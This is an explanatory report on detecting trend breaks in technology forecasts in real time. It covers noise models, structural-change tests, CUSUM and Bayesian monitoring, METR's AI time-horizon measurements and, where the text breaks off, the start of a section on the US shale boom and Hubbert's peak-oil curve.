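# Recognising trend breaks in technology-driven forecasts as they happen, from shale oil to AI compute and capabilities

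## What is a trend break, and why is it hard to see while it is happening?

A trend break is a lasting change in the process that generates a series of figures, so that the old trend no longer predicts them. Many technology forecasters plot past figures, such as the cost of solar panels, the output of an oil region or the computing power behind the largest AI models, and extend the trend if it looks steady. This works until a new technique changes the pace. US oil output rose after a long decline once companies learned to drill shale, American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, and since 2024 researchers have argued over whether AI systems are improving faster than they used to. When a break begins, the forecaster may see only one unusual figure, even if the change looks obvious on a chart ten years later.

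Economists usually call a trend break a "structural change". *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2013) defines this as an irregular and permanent change in a parameter of interest, such as a growth rate. A break is hard to see while it is happening mainly because nobody can yet observe whether the change is permanent.

### Growth on a logarithmic scale

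Many technology trends are roughly exponential, meaning the quantity grows by about the same percentage every year. On an ordinary chart, such a trend always seems to have just taken off, because the latest values are much larger than the earlier ones. A logarithmic scale corrects this by giving equal ratios equal height, so a rise from 1 to 2 takes up as much of the axis as a rise from 100 to 200. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope shows the growth rate, and a change in that rate appears as a bend.

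People quote the steepness either as growth per year or as a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every *d* months multiplies by 2^(12/*d*) in a year. One that doubles every 7 months therefore multiplies by about 3.3 in a year, and one that doubles every 4 months multiplies by 8. After two years, the first has grown about 11-fold and the second 64-fold.

The 7-month doubling time comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced a measure called the "time horizon". METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses it to score models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. The 2025 paper also calculated how errors would affect a forecast of when models reach one-month tasks. If the true time horizons were half as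 long as estimated, the date would slip by 0.6 years. If the true doubling time were twice as long, it would slip by 4.8 years. The second delay is larger because an error in slope lengthens the whole remaining wait, while halving the level adds only one doubling time. Forecasters therefore care a lot about whether a surprising point signals a change in slope or only in level.

### Four ways to leave the line

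In a slope change, the rate of growth changes. A level shift is a one-off lasting jump, after which growth continues at the old rate. A temporary jump later reverses. The fourth possibility is that the method of measurement has changed but the underlying trend has not. The types can also occur together. For example, Estima, which makes time-series software, lists a "full break", in which level and growth rate change at once.

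METR supplied a clean case of the measuring problem in January 2026, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes. It enlarged its set of test tasks from 170 to 228, revised or dropped some of the old ones, and scored 14 existing models again. Two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57% of their time horizons, and the much newer GPT-5 gained 55%. With the old end of the line lower and the new end higher, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models were the same ones as before. METR's own reading is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different spread of difficulty. (The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, in a fit that kept the old scores for the earliest models.)

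An invented example shows how little we can learn from the first few points. Suppose an index starts at 1 in year 0 and doubles every year, reaching 16 in year 4. In year 5 the trend predicts 32, but the index is 64. Without noise, the following years would be:

| Year | Old trend | Slope change (now ×4 a year) | Level shift | Temporary jump | New method that reads twice as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
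| 5 | 32 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 6 | 64 | 256 | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| 7 | 128 | 1,024 | 256 | 128 | 256 |
| 8 | 256 | 4,096 | 512 | 256 | 512 |

The four explanations give the same value in year 5. Exact readings would distinguish them in year 6, but suppose that a reading can easily be too high or too low by a factor of two. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of its measure of AI, puts its historical error bars at about that size and adds that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A reading of 128 in year 6 then fits every column, since it is half the value expected from a slope change and double the value expected from a temporary jump. Even in year 7, a reading of 512 could come from a slope change or a level shift. The slope change becomes distinguishable only in year 8, because its distance from the old line keeps growing.

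The level shift never becomes distinct in this way. It stays a factor of two above the old trend permanently, and distinguishing it from a temporary jump plus chance errors in the readings takes an average of many readings. The column for the new measuring method matches the level shift's in every row, so waiting won't separate them. Telling them apart requires measuring the same things with both methods, as METR did with its 14 models.

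Statisticians face the same problem. The manual for a widely sold software library, IMSL's *Time Series Analysis and Forecasting*, describes an algorithm that sorts odd observations into types, including temporary changes and level shifts, and warns that the algorithm cannot classify an odd observation that comes last in the series. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) write in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* that one large error may come from an outlier, a mis-measurement, a step in the level or a break in trend, and that a forecaster needs a second error to check which. The sign of a break in trend is a run of growing errors in the same direction.

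How many observations it takes to detect a break depends on the size of the break relative to the noise. Castle and colleagues simulated 10,000 series with 80 observations each before a break. When the change in growth per period was at least four times the standard deviation of the noise (its typical size), the first observation after the break stood out as abnormal more than 90% of the time. When the change was twice the standard deviation, reaching the same detection rate took two observations. After four or five observations, almost any break they tried was easy to detect. These results come from favourable conditions, with a long, stable history before the break and independent noise around a fixed line.

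### Two models of noise

Whether noise does behave like that changes the meaning of a surprising point. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, set the two usual assumptions side by side. Write *y* for the logarithm of the quantity, μ for its average growth per period, and *e* and *n* for random errors. With independent scatter round a fixed line,

$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t$$

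and with a random walk with drift,

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Under independent scatter, each year's deviation from the trend line is unrelated to the last, so the series is back near the line the next year. In a random walk, each year's value is the previous year's value plus the average step and a new shock. Each shock permanently shifts the series, so it has no fixed line to return to, and forecast errors grow with the horizon. If one shock has standard deviation *s*, the error after *h* periods has standard deviation *s*√*h*.

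Suppose the yearly noise in the invented index has a standard deviation of half a doubling. A forecaster draws the trend line in year 1, and the reading in year 5 is one doubling above it. If the noise is independent from year to year, this is a miss of two standard deviations. A miss at least that large happens about one time in twenty, so it is reasonable to suspect a trend break. If the noise follows a random walk, four yearly shocks have accumulated by year 5 and the standard deviation of the error is a full doubling, so a miss at least that large happens about one time in three.

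The following years also count differently under the two assumptions. Suppose the reading stays above the old line in years 6, 7 and 8. If the scatter is independent, years 5 to 8 provide four separate pieces of evidence for a break. Under a random walk, a single shock in year 5 raises every later point, so the three extra years add no evidence unless the yearly *steps* are also larger than usual. A level shift then hardly needs a break to explain it, because a random walk produces occasional large shocks anyway.

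Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk on the costs of 53 technologies by forecasting from past dates, using only the data available at the time. Its forecasts were more accurate on average than the fixed line's, especially over short horizons. They also found signs that shocks are positively correlated, so good years tend to follow each other and a short run of them is even less surprising. Most of their series had only 15 or 20 points, too few to be conclusive for any single technology, and they studied costs, not capabilities. Still, the random walk looks like the safer starting assumption for technology, though real series may well contain both lasting shocks to progress and measurement error.

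A random walk also makes it harder to estimate the old growth rate, and so to tell when a trend has departed from it. The natural estimate is the average step. Because the intermediate ups and downs cancel, this equals the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps. Nau warns in *Notes on the random walk model* that the estimate is very sensitive to how much history one uses. The problem is worst when the average step is small relative to the shocks, as with share prices, and milder for something that triples every year.

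### The end of the series

For a point in the middle of a series, the data on both sides help show where the trend runs. The latest point can only be compared with earlier data, yet forecasters rely on it to decide whether to suspect a break. According to Eklund and colleagues, standard tests typically assume that there are no breaks in the last 5% to 15% of the sample, which makes it "simply impossible" to detect a very recent break in real time. In a series of 20 annual figures, such a test cannot detect a break in the last one to three years.

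*The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2001) measured the size of this problem. The output gap is the distance between an economy's output and its trend, and central banks use it to judge whether to raise or cut interest rates. The paper applied eight methods of estimating the gap to US data as they stood in each quarter from the mid-1960s to 1997, then compared the results with estimates from the data of 2000. The later corrections were about as large as the gap itself. For five of the eight methods, the real-time estimate had the wrong sign more than 40% of the time.

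Data revisions cause part of the error, because statistical offices go on correcting their figures for years. To isolate this part, Orphanides and van Norden reran the methods on the final data, using only the quarters up to each date. Most of the error remained, so better first figures would have helped only a little. Forecasters mainly lacked the data from later quarters. For example, US growth slowed after 1973, and any modern chart can show the bend at that year. Orphanides and van Norden judged, from the debate of the time and from formal tests, that an economist could reasonably have built the slowdown into the trend only from 1977.

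Dating a trend break afterwards is a different task from recognising it as it happens. Years later, an analyst can fit one line to the data before the bend and another to the data after it, then find the date at which they join best. While the break is happening, the second line has too few points to fit reliably, but it is tempting to fit one anyway. *On the definition and identifiability of the alleged "hiatus" in global warming* illustrates the risk. For every year from 1984 to 2014, it computes the warming trend a scientist would have seen looking back over windows of 3 to 25 years. In short windows a pause in warming "has always been there", but in windows of 17 years or more the warming was statistically significant whichever year the scientist looked back from.

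AI figures are also revised, and the newest points can change the most. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. This cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, which by itself flattens the end of the trend line (METR, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer at the time, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, which fell to about 7 when METR left out the publicly available tasks. The estimate also fell, to 9 hours, when METR counted the model as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although that is a better record than its real one, the estimate fell because the curve was no longer being fitted to a few careless failures on easy tasks. The best model's time horizon is closest to the upper end of the task set, where few tasks constrain the fit and the estimate depends more on assumptions. Since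 May 2026, METR has warned alongside its results that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### False alarms and missed breaks

A forecaster watching for a trend break can raise a false alarm by announcing a break that has not happened, or can miss a real one by holding to the old trend after it has broken. Forecasters often detect a missed break eventually, and the error then lasts for the detection delay, the time between the break and the signal that it has happened.

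*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the conflict between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms with a simulated stream of readings. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the average rises by 0.1 from the 500th reading onward, too little to see by eye. An alarm sounds when a running tally of the evidence for a change crosses a threshold. With the threshold at 2, the alarm comes 60 readings after the change. A threshold of 1 would detect the change sooner, but it also triggers a false alarm at reading 112. No threshold avoids this trade-off, because the start of a break and an unlucky run of noise can produce similar numbers.

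There is a limit to what any method can do. Suppose the forecaster will accept one false alarm in every *N* readings on average, and the break moves the average reading by δ against noise of standard deviation σ. When false alarms are rare, the lower bound that Xie and colleagues give for the average delay comes to about

$$\frac{2\sigma^2 \ln N}{\delta^2}$$

Under a random walk with drift, a slope change is such a move in the average yearly step, so the bound applies to the invented index. If the forecaster accepts one false alarm a century, the delay is a little over two years when growth goes from one doubling a year to two, and about nine years when it goes from one doubling to one and a half. Halving the size of the break quadruples the delay, while cutting false alarms from one in 100 years to one in 10,000 only doubles it. These figures are rough, and they are optimistic because the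 bound assumes that the forecaster knows the new growth rate in advance.

Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) frames the problem as a balance between the loss from delay and the loss from false alarms. An analyst who can revise a spreadsheet next month can set a low threshold and tolerate some false alarms. A company about to spend billions on a gas terminal that will run for thirty years has more to lose both from a false alarm and from noticing a break two years late.

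## What can statistical tests detect, and how long do they take?

Statisticians use formal tests to tell a trend break from noise. Some tests search a complete data set for a break. Others, usually called monitoring tests, check a series each time a new figure arrives. Recognising a break as it happens requires monitoring tests, but these grew out of the tests for complete data and share many of their difficulties.

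### Tests on a complete data set

The economist Gregory Chow published the classic test in 1960. It requires the analyst to name the date of the suspected break in advance. The analyst fits one equation to the whole series, then fits separate equations to the parts before and after that date. A pair of equations always fits at least as well as one, so what matters is whether the improvement is larger than noise would produce. The statistic, which Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, sets out in a lecture on these methods, is

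$$F = \frac{(SSE_1 - SSE_2)/k}{SSE_2/(n-m)}$$

Here *SSE*₁ is the sum of squared errors from the single equation and *SSE*₂ is the sum from the pair. There are *n* observations, *k* is the number of coefficients that may change at the break, and *m* is the total number of coefficients in the pair. For example, in a series of 40 observations modelled by an equation with two coefficients, if splitting the series cuts the squared errors from 100 to 80, *F* is (20/2) ÷ (80/36), or 4.5. Chance alone produces a value above about 3.3 one time in twenty, so the analyst would report a break.

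That conclusion is valid only if the date came from outside the data, for example because a law took effect that day. A forecaster who sees a bend in a chart and then tests for a break there has already picked the date where the noise looks most like a break. In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed making this search explicit by computing *F* at every possible date and keeping the largest. Nobody knew how large the largest *F* would be by chance until Andrews (1993) worked out its distribution in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. Economists now call the procedure the Quandt–Andrews test.

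A test needs much stronger evidence of a break when it has to search for the date. According to the corrected table in Andrews (2003), the largest *F* in the two-coefficient example would have to exceed about 5.9 when the search covers the middle 70% of the sample, so the 4.5 that looked like a break at a known date is no longer enough. When only one coefficient may change, such as the average growth rate, the 5% critical value is 3.8 for a fixed date in mid-sample, 8.7 for a search over the middle 70% and 9.7 for a search over the middle 90%. The square roots of these values give the required change in standard errors, which is about two when the analyst knows the date and about three when the analyst has to search for it.

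Even the higher bar can be too low in a small sample. Hansen ran the test on a forecasting equation for US GDP, with quarterly data from 1960 to 2011 and seven coefficients. The largest statistic was 27, and by Andrews's theory a value that high should occur by chance only 0.8% of the time. Hansen then simulated many artificial series with no break, keeping the explanatory variables and the noise of the real data. The largest statistic got that high in 10.6% of them, so the result was no longer statistically significant. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, attribute this kind of poor performance to slow-moving explanatory variables and to noise whose size changes over time. Many technology series have both features.

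The search also estimates the date of the break as the split that leaves the smallest total squared error. For the GDP equation, the estimate was the last quarter of 1980. One standard method gave a 90% interval of 1979 to 1982, and another, designed for small breaks, gave 1981 to 2011. When a break is weak or absent, the data barely narrow down the date.

A series can break more than once. Trying every pair of dates is feasible, but trying every set of three soon becomes too slow. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron found an algorithm that handles any number of breaks in roughly the computing time needed for two. An analyst can also look for breaks one at a time, by finding one, splitting the series there, testing each part again, and then re-estimating the first date with the second one in place. This works because a one-break model fitted to a long series with two breaks tends to pick one of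 the real dates.

### Bent lines and information criteria

Many trend analysts skip these tests. They fit a straight line and a bent one to the logarithms of the data and let a formula choose between them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has compared curves in this spirit for its index of AI capabilities. A common choice of formula is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

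$$BIC = n\ln\left(\frac{SSE}{n}\right) + k\ln n$$

A lower score is better. The first term falls as the fit gets closer to the data, and the second adds a penalty of ln *n* for each of the *k* fitted parameters. A bend adds two parameters, the new slope and the date. With 20 observations, these raise the penalty by 6.0, so the bent line scores better if it cuts the sum of squared errors by at least 26%. An analyst who forgets to count the date as a parameter will accept a bend that cuts it by only 14%.

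The penalty of 6.0 is well below the threshold of 8.7 in Andrews's table for a search with one changing coefficient, and the penalty reaches 8.7 only when the series has about 77 observations. The comparison is rough, because his table is for series without a trend, but it suggests that BIC accepts a break on weaker evidence when the series is short. BIC also has no fixed false-alarm rate, and it selects the better of the two fits even if both are bad.

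A more serious problem is that this form of the formula assumes independent scatter. If the series is a random walk with drift, a bent line can fit much better than a straight one even when the bend is only a few accumulated shocks. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests that distinguish random walks from broken trends among the three major advances of the preceding fifteen years. A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by testing whether the average yearly or monthly step has changed, instead of testing the level for a bend.

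### Why recent breaks stay hidden

A search using the conventional statistic has to leave out the ends of the sample. When the candidate date is near the end, the second equation is fitted to only a few points and can match their noise almost perfectly. Dates still closer to the edge add more comparisons of this kind, and the largest statistic keeps growing. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* cites Andrews's result that this growth has no limit if the analyst excludes no dates, and proposes a rescaled statistic that covers every date.

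The usual advice is to trim 15% at each end, or 31 quarters in Hansen's GDP data. Trimming less makes false alarms more common. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, simulated 10,000 series, each with 652 monthly figures and no break. A test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so 5.9% of the time with 15% trimming and 8.6% of the time with 5% trimming. In series of only 120 months, the rate was about 9% even with 20% trimming.

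Andrews also devised a test for breaks near the end of the sample. The analyst takes the errors from the last few periods, say twelve quarters, and compares their size with that of every earlier run of twelve quarters. If hardly any earlier run has errors as large, something has probably changed. The test doesn't require fitting a second equation to the data after the break, so it works when a suspected break is only a few observations old. But the analyst must again name the date, and a rise in volatility can trigger the test even if the trend hasn't changed. The test also needs a long history. Seventeen earlier years of annual data contain only 15 overlapping three-year runs, too few to establish that an event is rarer than one in twenty.

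### Testing again with every new figure

A forecaster watching for a break will want to repeat the test each month. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, showed that anyone who keeps repeating a test designed for a single use will, with probability one, eventually announce a break that does not exist.

Suppose the forecast errors are pure noise and the forecaster tests after each new one whether their average differs from zero, at the 5% level. The first test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14% after five tests, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100. The rise slows because successive tests share most of their data, but it never stops. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem in probability, implies that the running total of the errors, divided by the square root of their number, will eventually exceed any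 fixed threshold.

Chu and colleagues proposed a threshold that rises over time. The forecaster first sets aside a historical period that is free of breaks and uses it to fit the trend and measure the noise. From then on, each new forecast error goes into a running sum. The general name for such a sum is CUSUM. With *T* historical observations and *t* observations in total, one version of their rule raises an alarm when the sum, measured in standard deviations of the noise, exceeds

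$$\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\frac{t}{T}\left(\ln\frac{t}{T} - \ln\alpha^2\right)}$$

in either direction. For long histories, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then about α, however long the monitoring goes on. With 100 historical observations and α = 5%, the boundary starts at about 24 standard deviations and has risen to about 37 after another 100 observations.

This protection delays detection. If the average of the series shifts by one standard deviation just as monitoring begins, the sum takes about 34 observations to reach the boundary. If the shift comes 100 observations later, the sum takes about 46 observations from the shift. Part of the added delay comes from the higher boundary, and part from the noise already in the sum.

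*Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change* (Otto and Breitung, 2020) reduces this second part by adding up the errors from the newest backwards. Suppose a one-standard-deviation shift follows 60 months without a shift, and nine more months have passed since. The ordinary sum has an expected value of 9 but includes the noise of all 69 months, so that value is only about 1.1 standard deviations from zero. The sum of the last nine errors has the same expected value but only nine months of noise, which puts it 3 standard deviations from zero. Since nobody knows in advance how many months to include, the monitoring version tries every starting point each month and uses a boundary that allows for the search.

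Later work extends this idea. *TWIN* (Bastian and Kutta, 2025) compares the most recent data with an equally long stretch of the earliest data. Its delay in detecting a late break grows only with a power of the logarithm of the time monitoring has already run, whereas the delay of standard monitoring tests grows in proportion to that time. The software package *gridcp* (2026) adapts a range of tests designed for complete data sets to monitoring by checking only some of the possible break dates after each new observation.

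Faster detection is not always better, because no real trend is constant and a sensitive enough monitor will eventually report a trivial change. *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (Bastian, Kutta and colleagues, 2025) tested four standard monitoring methods on 50 hours of blood sugar readings from a diabetic volunteer with an automatic insulin pump. All four raised an alarm before any reading left the normal range. The paper's own method requires the user to state in advance how large a change would matter. With that threshold set at 4 millimoles per litre, it raised no alarm. A technology forecaster could similarly decide that a change in growth from 30% to 31% a year is not worth detecting.

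### Page's CUSUM and the shortest possible delay

An older approach comes from factory quality control, where engineers expect occasional false alarms and care about how often they happen. The standard tool is still Page's CUSUM, a procedure E. S. Page introduced in 1954. We used it earlier on the simulated readings, with thresholds of 1 and 2.

The forecaster specifies the old average, the noise σ, and the size δ of the shift to look for. For each new reading, let *x* be its distance from the old average. The running tally *W* follows the rule

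$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \frac{\delta}{\sigma^2}\left(x_n - \frac{\delta}{2}\right)\right)$$

The added term is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the reading is if a shift has occurred than if it has not. Before a break the term is negative on average, but the tally cannot fall below zero, so a long period without a break does not delay a later alarm. After a break the term is positive on average and the tally climbs.

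If δ and σ both equal 1, each reading adds *x* − 0.5 to the tally. With the threshold set at 4.6, readings of 0.3, −1.1, 0.9, 1.8, 0.4, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.9 produce tallies of 0, 0, 0.4, 1.7, 1.6, 2.7, 3.4 and 4.8, so the alarm sounds at the eighth reading. Every reading is less than two standard deviations from the old average, so a rule that checked them one at a time against that limit would have missed the pattern.

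The threshold of 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100. When nothing has changed, the chance that noise carries the tally from zero up to a height *b* before it falls back is at most *e*^(−*b*), so the average wait for a false alarm is at least about *e*^*b* readings. To have at most one false alarm in *N* readings on average, the forecaster can therefore set *b* at ln *N*. After a break the tally climbs by a steady average amount per reading, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence and which amounts to the information each observation carries about the break. Dividing the height by the speed of the climb gives

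$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{average time between false alarms})}{\text{information per observation}}$$

When the average shifts by δ and the standard deviation is σ, the information per observation is δ²/2σ², and the delay equals the lower bound given earlier for any method. For a shift of one standard deviation, the information per observation is 0.5. With one false alarm per 100 observations, the delay is then ln(100) ÷ 0.5, or about 9 observations. The formula is most accurate when false alarms are rare. At one per 100 observations it overstates the delay, and a finer approximation gives about 6.

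*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) credits George Moustakides with a proof, published in 1986, that Page's procedure has the shortest worst-case delay of any procedure with the same average time to a false alarm. The 34 observations of the earlier monitoring test come from a much stricter requirement, a 5% chance of a false alarm over an unlimited future. The choice between them depends on whether the forecaster can tolerate occasional false alarms.

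The proof assumes that the forecaster knows the old average, the noise and the new average. If the forecaster guesses the new average wrong and the real shift is less than half of δ, the tally drifts down even after the break, and only random noise will set off the alarm. A forecaster who tunes the procedure to detect a doubling of the growth rate may never notice an acceleration of 30%.

### Probabilities instead of alarms

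Bayesian changepoint detection gives a running probability that the trend has changed. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a version that estimates the "run length", the number of observations since the last break. The forecaster starts with a hazard rate, the probability of a break in any one period. At each step, every possible run length either grows by one or drops to zero, and the method reweights the possibilities by how well each predicted the new figure.

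A low hazard rate limits false alarms, as a high threshold does in other tests. Suppose a forecaster thinks such trends break about once in 100 periods, and a new figure is 20 times as likely if a break has just happened as if none had. The odds of a break are then 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%. A second figure of the same kind raises it to about 80%. Frequent checks need no correction, because each one uses the same prior odds and all the data so far. If the hazard rate and the model of the noise are right, suspected breaks that the forecaster considers 80% likely will be real 80% of the time.

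Adams and MacKay applied the method to 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well, to share returns from 1972 to 1975 and to a century of coal mine explosions. In the drilling data, the estimated run length dropped to zero at the visible jumps between layers of rock, and the forecast's error band then widened because there were few data from the new layer. The method treats observations within a run as independent, so for a random walk it should be applied to the changes between observations rather than to their level.

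The probabilities can also swing widely when the forecaster has to estimate the model from the same data. Van Norden describes a related model by James Kahn and Robert Rich, in which US productivity growth switches between a high and a low state. In September 2006, the model's estimated probability that growth had been in the low state in the first quarter of that year was well under 10%. By December 2008 the estimate for that same quarter was over 95%, and fifteen months later it was below 60%.

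### Watching forecast errors and several series at once

Forecasters can look for a break by monitoring the errors of the forecast they already use. Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov (2025), in *Online detection of forecast model inadequacies using forecast errors*, apply Page's CUSUM to one-step-ahead errors, whether the forecast comes from an equation, a neural network or an expert's judgement. This saves time because the forecaster doesn't have to fit a new model to data from after the break, which would take at least another year of data if the series has a yearly season.

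Monitoring forecast errors for a break works only if the forecast does not adapt too fast. In one simple model, the forecast for the next period carries over a share φ of the current deviation from the average. A lasting shift of size δ then leaves errors of only δ(1 − φ) after the first period, so if φ is 0.9, those errors are a tenth the size of the shift. For a random walk with drift, a level shift causes a single large error, while a slope change causes an error of the same average size every period, so the errors can help to tell the two apart.

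Many forecasts give probabilities, which can be wrong even when the central estimate is fine. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, test such forecasts with "e-values". An e-value is like the money held by a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the forecast each period at the odds it implies. If the forecast is sound, this amount does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the analyst checks. Using this method on inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, they found evidence against the forecasts during major breaks that tests on the whole sample often missed.

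A new technology may affect many data series, and monitoring them together can shorten the delay in detecting a break. If *p* series have independent noise and all shift by the same number of standard deviations, each period provides *p* times as much information as a single series would, and the ideal delay falls to 1/*p* of its single-series length. In practice, noise is correlated across series and only some of them break. *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection* (2025) finds that the delay depends heavily on how many of the series change.

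Groen, Kapetanios and Price (2009), in *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, built a detector that keeps a running sum of errors for each series and raises an alarm when the largest sum crosses a boundary. The boundary rises slowly with the number of series, because each one adds another chance of a false alarm. They tried the detector on about 80 components of the UK retail prices index from 2001 onwards. It signalled a possible break in 2005, while tests on the overall index found nothing. In hindsight there was some evidence for a break, though Groen and colleagues call it less than overwhelming and saw no break in the version of the index that excludes mortgage interest. This kind of alarm also does not identify what has changed.

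A test can monitor different kinds of series together. *Online detection of distributional changes for time series in metric spaces* (2026) monitored errors in forecasts of Texas electricity demand together with the gap between next-day and real-time power prices. The method signalled a change on 13 September 2021, one day before Hurricane Nicholas made landfall, while a rival method gave no signal. The hurricane was a temporary disturbance, so this early detection provides little evidence about whether the method could recognise a lasting break.

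### A worked example

Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year and a forecaster observes it monthly. The growth rate then doubles, adding δ = 1.25 points a month. Assume for now that the forecaster knows the old trend exactly and knows the month in which the break would have happened. The forecaster will report a break when *z*, the size of the change divided by its standard error, reaches 3.

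With independent scatter of σ = 2 points, the index is on average δ above the old line after one month, 2δ after two months and *t*δ after *t* months. The best test gives more weight to later months, because the expected gap is wider there. After *n* months, the expected value of *z* is

$$z = \frac{\delta\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + n^2}}{\sigma}$$

After three months this is 1.25 × √14 ÷ 2, or 2.3. After four months it is 1.25 × √30 ÷ 2, or 3.4, so detection takes about four months.

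Now suppose that the index follows a random walk whose monthly shocks have a standard deviation of *s* = 1.5 points. The evidence then lies in the monthly steps, whose average has risen by δ. Over *n* months, the average step has a standard error of *s*/√*n*, so

$$z = \frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{s}$$

This reaches 3 when √*n* = 3 × 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 3.6, or after about 13 months. The wait is three times as long even though the monthly noise is smaller.

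A 1.3-fold acceleration adds only 0.375 points a month. The table gives the expected *z* in all four cases.

| Months since the break | Slope ×2, independent scatter | Slope ×2, random walk | Slope ×1.3, independent scatter | Slope ×1.3, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 10.6 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 13 | 17.9 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| 144 | 627 | 10.0 | 188 | 3.0 |

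The smaller acceleration takes about 9 months to detect under independent scatter and 144 months (12 years) under a random walk. The gap is so large because the delay under a random walk grows with the inverse square of δ, so a break 3.3 times smaller takes 11 times as long to detect. Under independent scatter, the distance from the line keeps widening, so a smaller break lengthens the delay much less.

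These are the months at which the *expected* *z* reaches 3, when a real series has only about an even chance of being over the threshold. Detecting the doubling with 90% probability takes 5 months under independent scatter and 27 under a random walk.

The threshold has to be higher when the date of the break is unknown. A forecaster who knew the date and tested only once could use a *z* of about 2, which takes 6 months to reach under the random walk. By Andrews's table, a threshold of 3 roughly covers one search for the date, but it gives no lasting protection against the false alarms that come from testing every month. Page's CUSUM gives that protection and doesn't need a date. Under the random walk, the doubling provides 1.25² ÷ (2 × 1.5²), or about 0.35, units of information a month. The delay formula then gives ln 120 ÷ 0.35, or about 14 months, if one false alarm is allowed every ten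 years, and about 20 months if one is allowed every hundred years. Under independent scatter, raising the threshold from 3 to 4 adds only one month.

Uncertainty about the old trend can matter even more. Suppose the forecaster has to estimate the old slope from *m* months of history. Under a random walk, the standard error of the change in the average step becomes

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}}$$

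New data reduce only the first term. The doubling takes 13 months to detect if the earlier slope is known, 17 with five years of history, and 28 with two. With 13 months of history or less, the expected *z* never reaches 3, however long the forecaster waits. The same is true of the 1.3-fold acceleration with less than twelve years of history. If the scatter is independent, the doubling takes only 5 months to detect with two years of history and 6 with one. The assumption about noise therefore matters more than the choice of test, and a short series often contains too little data to test that assumption.

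The random-walk formula gives detection times close to those found with real productivity figures. Van Norden simulated breaks in Canadian labour productivity, which had grown by 1.4% a year on average, and applied Andrews's end-of-sample test at the 5% level, using the correct break date. The test had an even chance of detecting the break after about six quarters when growth doubled and after about five years when it rose by half. The noise in quarterly growth was about 1.7 percentage points at an annual rate. With that noise and a threshold of 1.96, the formula gives six quarters for the doubling and a little under six years for the smaller rise.

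Those simulations leave out revisions to the data. To see how revisions affect the results, van Norden ran the test on each version of the Canadian figures that Statistics Canada published from 1990 to 2009. Strong evidence of a change in productivity growth in early 1999 disappeared in May 2002, when the agency revised its GDP figures. More often, especially in the 1990s, a revision produced strong evidence of a break where the original figures had shown none. Even with the right test and a large enough break, a forecaster would still have had to wait several years for revised data that showed the break.

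## Why did forecasters miss the shale boom?

US oil output peaked in 1970, fell for most of the next four decades and then more than doubled in ten years. Gas output began rising a little earlier. The change was so large that even simple tests would have detected it quickly, yet most forecasters underestimated it for years. They could see that output was rising but had reasons to think the rise would soon end.

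### Hubbert's curve

Many of those reasons went back to M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) started from the fact that the output of a finite resource begins at zero and must eventually return to zero. On a chart of yearly output, the area under the curve equals the total amount ever produced, so anyone who can estimate that total has little freedom in how to draw the rest of the curve. American companies had produced 52.5 billion barrels of oil by the start of 1956. Hubbert estimated the eventual total at 150 billion, which put the peak at about 1965. Raising the estimate to 200 billion delayed the peak only to about 1970.

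Hubbert drew these curves by hand and later based them on the logistic equation, as Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, recounts. Write *Q* for the oil produced so far, *U* for the ultimate total and *k* for the initial growth rate. Yearly output is then

$$P = kQ\left(1 - \frac{Q}{U}\right)$$

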